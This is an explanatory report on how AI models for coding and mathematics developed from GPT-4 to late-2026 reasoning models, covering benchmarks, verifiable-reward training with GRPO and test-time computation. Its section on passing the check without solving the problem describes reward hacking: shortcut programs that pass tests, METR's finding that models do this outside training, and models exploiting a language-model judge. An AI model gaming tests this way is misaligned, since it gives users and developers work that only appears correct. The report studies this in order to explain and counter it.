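# AI coding and mathematics from GPT-4 to reasoning models, and their use by professional engineers

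## What GPT-4 could do, and which models followed it

Nearly all the AI systems that write software and prove theorems today are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-4, one such model, in March 2023. It could write a short function on request but failed most of the hard programming problems its testers set. By late 2026 its successors could work for days on a whole program, or write a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. The change came partly from new training methods and partly from the software around the models, which let them open files, run commands and see the results.

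### How companies build a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Ergo, a large model that Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026).

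Training starts with pre-training. The developer runs the model over an enormous stock of existing text and adjusts the parameters, step by step, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the stock for GPT-4 only as public data, such as internet text, plus data that OpenAI licensed from other firms. Much public text is program code. To train Codex, an OpenAI model of 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share their work. (OpenAI later gave the name Codex to its coding agent as well.)

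Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For GPT-4, the scores were based on human judgements of which answer was better. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage, which suggests that it changed the model's manner more than its ability. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, came from reinforcement learning in which an automatic check scores the answers instead.

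A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on the steps it has already written. GPT-4 users who wanted such steps generally had to ask for them.

On their own, all of these models only output text. A coding agent is a model run in a loop with tools. When the model outputs an instruction to read a file, edit it or run a command, the surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text.

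### Answers that a computer can check

This report covers coding and mathematics together because a computer can often check whether an answer in either field is right. For example, a program can grade a function by running it on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones, while an essay needs a reader to grade it.

HumanEval, the coding benchmark that OpenAI used for GPT-4, consists of 164 problems written by Chen and colleagues. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function and a description in English, and the model has to write the body of the function. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the sum is 12, because Python counts positions from zero. An answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its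 problem, of which there are 7.7 on average.

The problems had to be new because the training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems. When a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their solutions, which is called contamination, the benchmark can end up measuring memory instead of skill. Chen and colleagues also dropped the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because two correct programs can look completely different, and in their trials wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

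HumanEval's scoring rule allows for several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts (they used 200), counted the c that passed, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized handfuls that contain no good attempt, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. If one attempt in 200 passes, pass@1 for that problem is half a percent and pass@100 is 50%, since a random hundred of the two hundred includes the good one half the time.

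That gap is useful only to someone who can identify a correct attempt. The original Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, and a version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7%. When this second version made 100 attempts at each problem and Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick a working one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the tests.

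In mathematics, a contest problem usually has a known final answer, which a program can compare with the model's. A proof is harder to grade unless someone writes it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Automatic checks vary in strength. Code can pass eight tests and still fail on a ninth input, and a model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Much of the work in coding and mathematics has no automatic check and consists of judgement tasks, such as choosing which feature to build or which research question to pursue.

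### GPT-4's scores in 2023

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval at the first attempt, against 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had predicted part of this result before the training run ended. It fitted a power law to the pass rates of smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, and extended the curve to GPT-4. Under this law, the average of −log(pass rate) is proportional to the training computation raised to a fixed negative power. The forecasts excluded the 15 hardest problems and were largely accurate on the rest, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

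GPT-4 did worse on harder problems. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On Codeforces, which runs programming contests and rates entrants much as chess federations rate players, OpenAI put the model's rating at 392, below the fifth percentile. *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas* (2023) reports similar results on six of the hardest exercises from a third site, CodeWars. GPT-4 failed five and solved the sixth at once, which made the experimenters suspect that the sixth had been in its training data.

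GPT-4 did well on school mathematics but poorly on competition problems. It scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and 92% on a benchmark of grade-school word problems, though OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in the pre-training data. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a multiple-choice contest for American secondary-school pupils, and 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a contest for younger pupils. Blind guessing would also earn 30 on average on the AMC 10, which has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer.

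### Snippets and codebases

HumanEval tests standalone functions, but a company's codebase may run to thousands of files that call one another, so a change in one place can break something in another. If an engineer in 2023 asked GPT-4 to correct how a billing program rounded its prices, the model had only the text the engineer pasted in. If the program already had a rounding function in another file, GPT-4 could not look it up and might well call a plausibly named function that did not exist. It could not run its code either, so the engineer would find the mistake only when trying it. Pasting in more of the program helped only up to a point, because the standard version's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was about 8,000 tokens, probably under a thousand lines of code.

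OpenAI reported at the time that GPT-4 "hallucinated" (stated invented facts), made reasoning errors, did not double-check its work, and could write code with security holes. Its knowledge mostly stopped at September 2021, so it could write outdated code for a programming library that changed in 2022. The model's confidence was also not much of a guide to whether it was right. Before the later training, the probability it gave to an answer on a set of exam questions closely matched how often such answers were right, but afterwards the match was clearly worse.

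Most of this was tolerable for a snippet, because a person could read ten lines, run them and throw them away. SWE-bench is a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. The best score on it was about 2% until 2024, when Devin, an early coding agent, raised it to nearly 14%, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of the year 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

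### The models since GPT-4

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models, the main rivals to OpenAI's models in coding. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its next two successors were the first models to show impressive skill in coding and tool use. Anthropic is describing its own products, but the timing is plausible. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI responded with an agent built on versions of GPT-5 specialised for code, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*. By the end of 2025, such agents were splitting long jobs among several sub-agents, each with its own context window.

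Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In its *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), the company's internal testers said that the model could find the fix for a complex bug spanning several systems, and that tasks nearly impossible for another Claude model a few weeks earlier were now within reach. Anthropic also gave the model the two-hour test it sets for applicants to its performance engineering team, and reported that it scored higher than every human candidate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* notes that the model got this score by working on several solutions in parallel and keeping the best, and that it tied with the strongest human candidate when it worked on only one.

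| Model | Maker | Released | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Wrote usable short functions from a description in English |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Brought coding and tool use to a level that early agents could build on |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | A reasoning model whose maker published its parameters and described its training |
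| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Could use tools, such as web search and Python, in the middle of its working |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Put quick answers and long reasoning into one product |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | Tied with the best human on Anthropic's engineering test, at a third of Opus 4's price |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | A model that Anthropic kept to a restricted group of users |
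| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Opened the GPT-6 series |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | Made long agent runs cheaper |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Up to 30% faster than 5.1, and cheaper |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, with fewer tokens per task by OpenAI's account |

Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, can break into software that people had believed secure, according to *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic therefore gives Mythos only to users it has vetted and sells the same model to the public as Fable, with safeguards that block risky requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the September versions the most advanced in the world for coding. Anthropic also cut by 75% the charge for text that the model has already processed,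 as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. The cut matters for agents on long jobs because they repeatedly reread the same files and notes.

Anthropic's main demonstration of Fable 5.2 was an operating system. One Anthropic engineer gave the model an empty folder and asked for a prototype. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), more than 1,000 sub-agents then wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop, with drivers, file storage and a windowed interface. The demonstration comes from the company selling the model, and a prototype that boots may still be hard to maintain, but GPT-4 could not have run any of the code.

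GPT-6.2 Astra has had a more mixed reception. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers reported cleaner code and fewer rounds of revision, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter thezvi, gathered reactions from users and found most of them negative, although the research group Epoch AI rates the model level with Fable on its capability index. A team at the company Every found that it stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish, but several people who used it for mathematics were delighted. Mowshowitz himself concluded that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to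 work out what its user wants. His sample includes only people who chose to reply, so it is weak evidence, but reactions tended to be better for work that a computer can check than for work that it cannot.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, as listed in its *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Amazon followed on 2 December with Ergo, whose parameters anyone may download. According to Mediasat, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous generation of OpenAI and Anthropic models, on Amazon's own set of tasks. Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next generation from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards first, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

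## How models are trained to reason with rewards a computer can check

Reasoning models learn from automatic scores that researchers call verifiable rewards. The developer takes a base model, one that has only gone through pre-training, and has it attempt thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, so much of what outsiders know comes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek described its R1 models in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and then in the journal *Nature* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

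### One step of training

A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 15. It writes, say, eight solutions, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Two give the correct answer, 19. Four give 22 because they add the 16 multiples of 6 to the 6 multiples of 15, which counts 30, 60 and 90 twice. The last two contain other mistakes. A checking program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the tokens of the correct solutions become slightly more probable and those of the wrong ones slightly less.

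The check covers only the final answer, so training makes the correct steps in a wrong solution less likely along with the mistake. Four of the wrong solutions, for example, include a correct count of the multiples. This is wasteful, but it should mostly even out over many attempts, because correct counts also appear in the right solutions and the mistake of forgetting the overlap rarely does.

DeepSeek used 32 problems in each step, with 16 attempts at each. Its main experiment ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

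### The checkers

For mathematics, the checker usually compares the model's final answer with a known correct one, and the model has to put its answer in a set place, such as a box. R1's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions, from school exams to olympiad problems, and every answer was a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

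Lean can check a proof only after the problem has been translated into Lean and a proof has been found. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean during training to confirm final answers when there was no reference answer to compare them with. The system can reject a correct answer if the translation or the search for a proof fails.

For code, the checker runs the program on tests. R1's data had 17,000 competition problems, each with hidden tests of correctness and speed, and 8,000 bugs from real projects on GitHub. In a bug-fixing task, the model gets a description of the problem, the faulty code and unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). The faulty code fails at least some of these tests, and a fix counts as correct if the tests pass.

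Good tests can be hard to get. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that do not publish their tests, so it had one of its older models write programs that generate test inputs. It then ran old contest entries on the resulting tests and threw out any test that an entry known to be correct failed. From the rest, it kept tests that caught entries known to be wrong.

A program can sometimes check an answer without a stored solution to compare it with. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid is hard, but a short program can tell whether a filled grid obeys the rules. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 kinds of puzzle, each with one program that produces new examples and another that checks solutions. They then trained a small model on 16,000 puzzles of these kinds, none of which came from mathematics data. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an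 American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school pupils, rose from 9.8% to 14.0%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some of what a model learns from one kind of checkable problem carries over to another.

### How GRPO turns scores into changes

DeepSeek's training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the thing in training, here the language model.) GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

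A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In the example with eight attempts and two passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The total for the two passes is equal in size to the total for the six failures, with the opposite sign.

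When a share p of the attempts at a problem passes, each pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With 16 attempts, a single success on a hard problem gets +3.87 and a single failure on an easy one gets −3.87, so these rare results have a large effect on training.

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. The same happens if all eight fail. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, so training needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes. He and colleagues tested their puzzles on a model beforehand and removed any kind that did not get harder at higher difficulty settings, often because the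 model always or never solved it.

The full quantity that GRPO tries to increase is the average, over problems and attempts, of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability the current model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave that attempt when generating it. The ratio starts at 1. The total increases when the ratio rises for an attempt with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage.

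The ratio is needed because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the model had changed from the one that wrote the attempts. The clip limits how far training can change the model using these older attempts. With ε at 0.2, for instance, training gains nothing from making a good attempt more than 20% more likely. DeepSeek set ε at 10 for R1, a very loose limit, and reported that low values lose much of the training signal while high ones can make training unstable.

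D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, which is penalized, and β sets the size of that penalty. DeepSeek kept β at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could end a run far from where it started.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict from a partial solution how well it will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the first, and the prediction is hard because a long solution may later revise its earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is probably that it requires less computation.

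### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

With DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested how far this training could go by itself. It started from the base version of its V3 model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. It instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own marked section. It rewarded the model for answering correctly and for using the markers.

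Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts, the score was 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average score of people who take the exam.

The solutions also grew longer during training, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The training didn't directly reward length or rechecking, but longer solutions were evidently right more often. Part of the gain depended on how long the solutions were allowed to be. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped.

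R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked human solutions, but the model had already seen some in pre-training. According to the preprint, the pre-training data for V3, its base model, included much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones.

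R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and built R1 in four stages, two of imitation and two of reinforcement learning. For the first imitation examples, it had people and another model rewrite correct solutions from R1-Zero in a more natural style.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
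|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 43.2% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 39.6% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 1,687 | 44.6% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of a larger mix of solutions and other text | 78.1% | 1,746 | 45.6% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and preference scores | 79.8% | 2,029 | 49.2% |

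Imitating a small set of readable solutions left the first version of R1 well behind R1-Zero in mathematics, but most of the gap closed after the next round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, though OpenAI and DeepSeek tested their models differently. Progress was slower on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench bugs. DeepSeek says that running a real project's tests takes so long that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and that R1 is therefore not hugely better than V3 at them.

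### Does the training add ability?

R1-Zero's score at one attempt rose fivefold. The model may have learned to solve problems that had been beyond it, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving base models and their trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. They compared the models by pass@k, which HumanEval also uses to measure performance over several attempts.

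Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

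Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the base version of a model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy at one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

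With enough attempts, a model will hit on some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had written at least one sound solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written solutions like the trained model's. On the AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two problems. They concluded that the training brings out reasoning that the base model already has. Distillation, in which a small model imitates a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A distilled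 model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests one reason why a model might lose the ability to solve some problems during training. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, most groups of attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing about that problem from them. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems may make the rare successful approach even rarer. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still ended up below the base model's. Making its output more random at test time also helped only a little.

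These experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and mostly much shorter training than R1-Zero's. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually overtake the base model. Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. They trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model never did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues, and proposes a curriculum, which means choosing the order in which the model is given problems. This could plausibly help, because a model that never solves a problem now may sometimes solve it after practising on easier ones.

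The narrowing may also depend on the reward. Chen, Fu and colleagues report that models trained with their Lean-based reward matched models trained on reference answers at one attempt, and beat them at many attempts, with more varied solutions. This compares trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that either went beyond its base model.

A decisive experiment on whether this training gives a model new abilities would start with problems written after the base model's training data was collected, and keep those that the base model fails in many thousands of attempts. It would then train the model on other problems, for as long as R1-Zero was trained, and test it on the ones it had failed. A person or Lean would have to check the reasoning. Even then, the earlier failures wouldn't prove that the base model could never solve those problems, because random typing would eventually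 produce any proof. But if the trained model needs ten attempts where the base model needs a billion, it has gained a new ability for a user's purposes.

The dispute matters more for forecasts than for many practical purposes, since an engineer who asks for a bug fix usually wants the first attempt to work. If Yue and colleagues are right, this kind of training will stop improving a model once it reliably does what its base model could do occasionally. Further progress will then have to come from better base models, stronger teachers or a different kind of reinforcement learning. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of action and feedback might do more. Coding agents now work on such multi-round tasks.

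### Passing the check without solving the problem

Training reinforces whatever passes the check, even if the developer didn't want it. Suppose a model must write a function that finds the longest word in a sentence, and in every test the longest word happens to come last. A program that just returns the last word will pass. If one of eight attempts does this and another solves the problem properly, both get an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found in its evaluations that models also do it outside training.

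Answer matching has the same weakness. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind right answers to hard problems. Their trained model got right answers to six AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, but for two of the six, none of its right answers had sound working. The same was true of 2 in 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that it solved. The base model did about as well, with one in six and one in 25. These numbers are too small to show that training made the problem worse, but they show that answer matching sometimes rewards bad reasoning on hard problems, where GRPO gives each success the most weight.

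One remedy is to make the checker stricter before training starts. DeepSeek tried its contest tests on entries known to be wrong, because tests that catch real mistakes leave less room for shortcuts. In another approach, He and colleagues had a language model check each puzzle for loopholes that would let a solver skip the intended reasoning. The model sent faulty puzzles back for revision, and the researchers discarded those that failed again. Both methods depend on a person or model thinking of the shortcut in advance, and DeepSeek's also needs a supply of wrong entries.

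Checkers are weakest when there is no reference answer. Some researchers then reward whichever answer the model gives most often. In the example about multiples of 6 and 15, this would reward the four solutions that said 22 and make that mistake even more common in later attempts. Chen, Fu and colleagues also take the most common answer, but they send it to Lean and reward it only if Lean accepts a proof. If Lean does not, they penalise that answer and give the others small rewards or penalties, depending on how many attempts agree on each. If they gave every attempt zero instead, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The drawback of their method is that it penalises a right answer when that answer is the most common but the search for a proof fails.

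DeepSeek avoided using a language model to score R1's mathematics and code because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit such a judge. Writing and general helpfulness can't be checked against a test suite or stored answer, so for these DeepSeek had to use models trained to predict which response people would prefer. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

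## What more computation at answer time adds

After training ends, a user can still get a better answer by using more computation on the question. The model can write out more reasoning before it answers, make many attempts and have software choose one by a vote or a check, or run as several agents that share the work. A developer pays for training once, but this computation costs money every time someone asks a question.

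OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, was the first clear public demonstration of what more computation at answer time adds. It compares o1 on the 2024 AIME with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first.

| System | Average score out of 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, most common answer in 64 attempts | 12.5 | 83% |
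| o1, best of 1,000 attempts according to a learned scoring function | 13.9 | 93% |

A score of 13.9 would put o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. Most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o came from its training and the longer reasoning that came with it. Voting did little for GPT-4o. In the post's appendix, which gives a slightly lower single-attempt score for that model, a vote over 64 attempts raised the score from 9.3% to only 13.4%.

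### Longer working

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer chain of thought means more computation on the problem. OpenAI's post shows that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly as the model used more computation on each answer.

Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, tried to separate the effects of longer reasoning and training. He drew a line through a reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and compared it with the base model's score. He attributed the gap between the two to training, and the rise along the line to longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gain on three benchmarks.

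The training still mattered. In one of Ord's examples, it let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Earlier chat models tended to repeat themselves without making progress when they wrote for that long.

### Choosing among many attempts

If a model passes 3 of 10 attempts at a problem, the pass@k formula from HumanEval puts its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts at

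1 − C(7, 2) / C(10, 2) = 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53

because there are 45 ways to choose two attempts from the ten, and 21 of those pairs contain two failures. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives results that are consistently too low. It treats the two attempts as though the same failure could come up twice. The error is larger when there are fewer attempts to draw from, and researchers don't all use the same number. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites a team that drew 200 attempts from some models and 20 from others.

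The second attempt doesn't help someone who can't tell which of the two is right, because a random pick between them still has only a 0.3 chance of being correct.

A vote can help without a checker if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In the earlier example about multiples of 6 and 15, a vote would return the wrong answer, 22, and more attempts would make that result more certain if the model kept making the mistake as often. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, voting used 64 times the computation and lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. In physics, the score rose from 92.8% to 94.2%.

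If a reliable checker can identify correct answers, a model needs only one right attempt, however rare. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) describes an experiment called Large Language Monkeys, in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the best result. The share of problems solved kept rising over much of that range. Ord notes that the method is practical only where answers are easy to check.

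### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school pupils. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. Each problem is divided into subtasks that earn points separately. According to OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company entered the 2024 contest under the same limits with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming.

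o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and OpenAI's researchers designed a procedure for choosing among them. The model first wrote other programs to generate random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. Software ran the candidates on 256 inputs and grouped those whose outputs all matched. It ranked the groups by a learned scoring function, by errors on the generated inputs and by results on the contest's public tests. Then it submitted the top program from the top group for each subtask in turn, beginning with the hardest. Once a program solved a subtask, the software could also reject candidates for a larger subtask if they disagreed with it on the smaller one.

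o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi could therefore write enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure didn't include enough of them in the 50 submissions.

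o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI had it make 1,024 attempts at each whole problem and simply submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 did much of the checking in its own working. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. In one case it tested its fast program this way on random strings of up to four letters.

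OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, and o3 had more training, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of the selection method. o3 could also still submit 50 solutions per problem to the official tests. But the result suggests that training can replace much hand-designed selection.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in simulated Codeforces contests, where o1 had a rating of 1,673 and o1-ioi 1,807. Throwing out programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi to 2,092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214, so the simplest check gave most of the gain. o3 reached 2,724 without the procedure, ahead of 99.8% of human competitors. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11.

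### Agents that share work

A team of agents can divide a job and exchange messages. Each agent has its own context window, so the team can handle more material than one agent can hold at once. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained why this teamwork was hard to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

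Much of the benefit of adding agents so far is speed. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10. Teams of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

Economists describe this kind of crowding with a number λ, where N workers together do N^λ times as much work as one. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for people. At those values, 100 agents would take between four and ten hours to do a job that takes one agent 100 hours, and would use four to ten times as much computation.

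In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents increases a team's speed much more than the difficulty of the problems it can solve. He says the clearest evidence on large teams shows logarithmic or weaker gains, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount or less. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like.

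A paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which Understanding AI also covers, gives some evidence against his view. On certain benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where progress can be checked along the way. These are only a few cases, so it is still unclear whether a team can do things that a single agent with enough time can't.

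### What the computation costs

On many benchmarks, over the middle of the range,

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(computation)

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads OpenAI's chart for o1 as showing a rise from about 20% to 80% on the AIME for 100 times the computation, which makes b about 30 points. If an accuracy of 20% costs $1 a question, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. Beyond that the curve flattens, since no score can exceed 100%.

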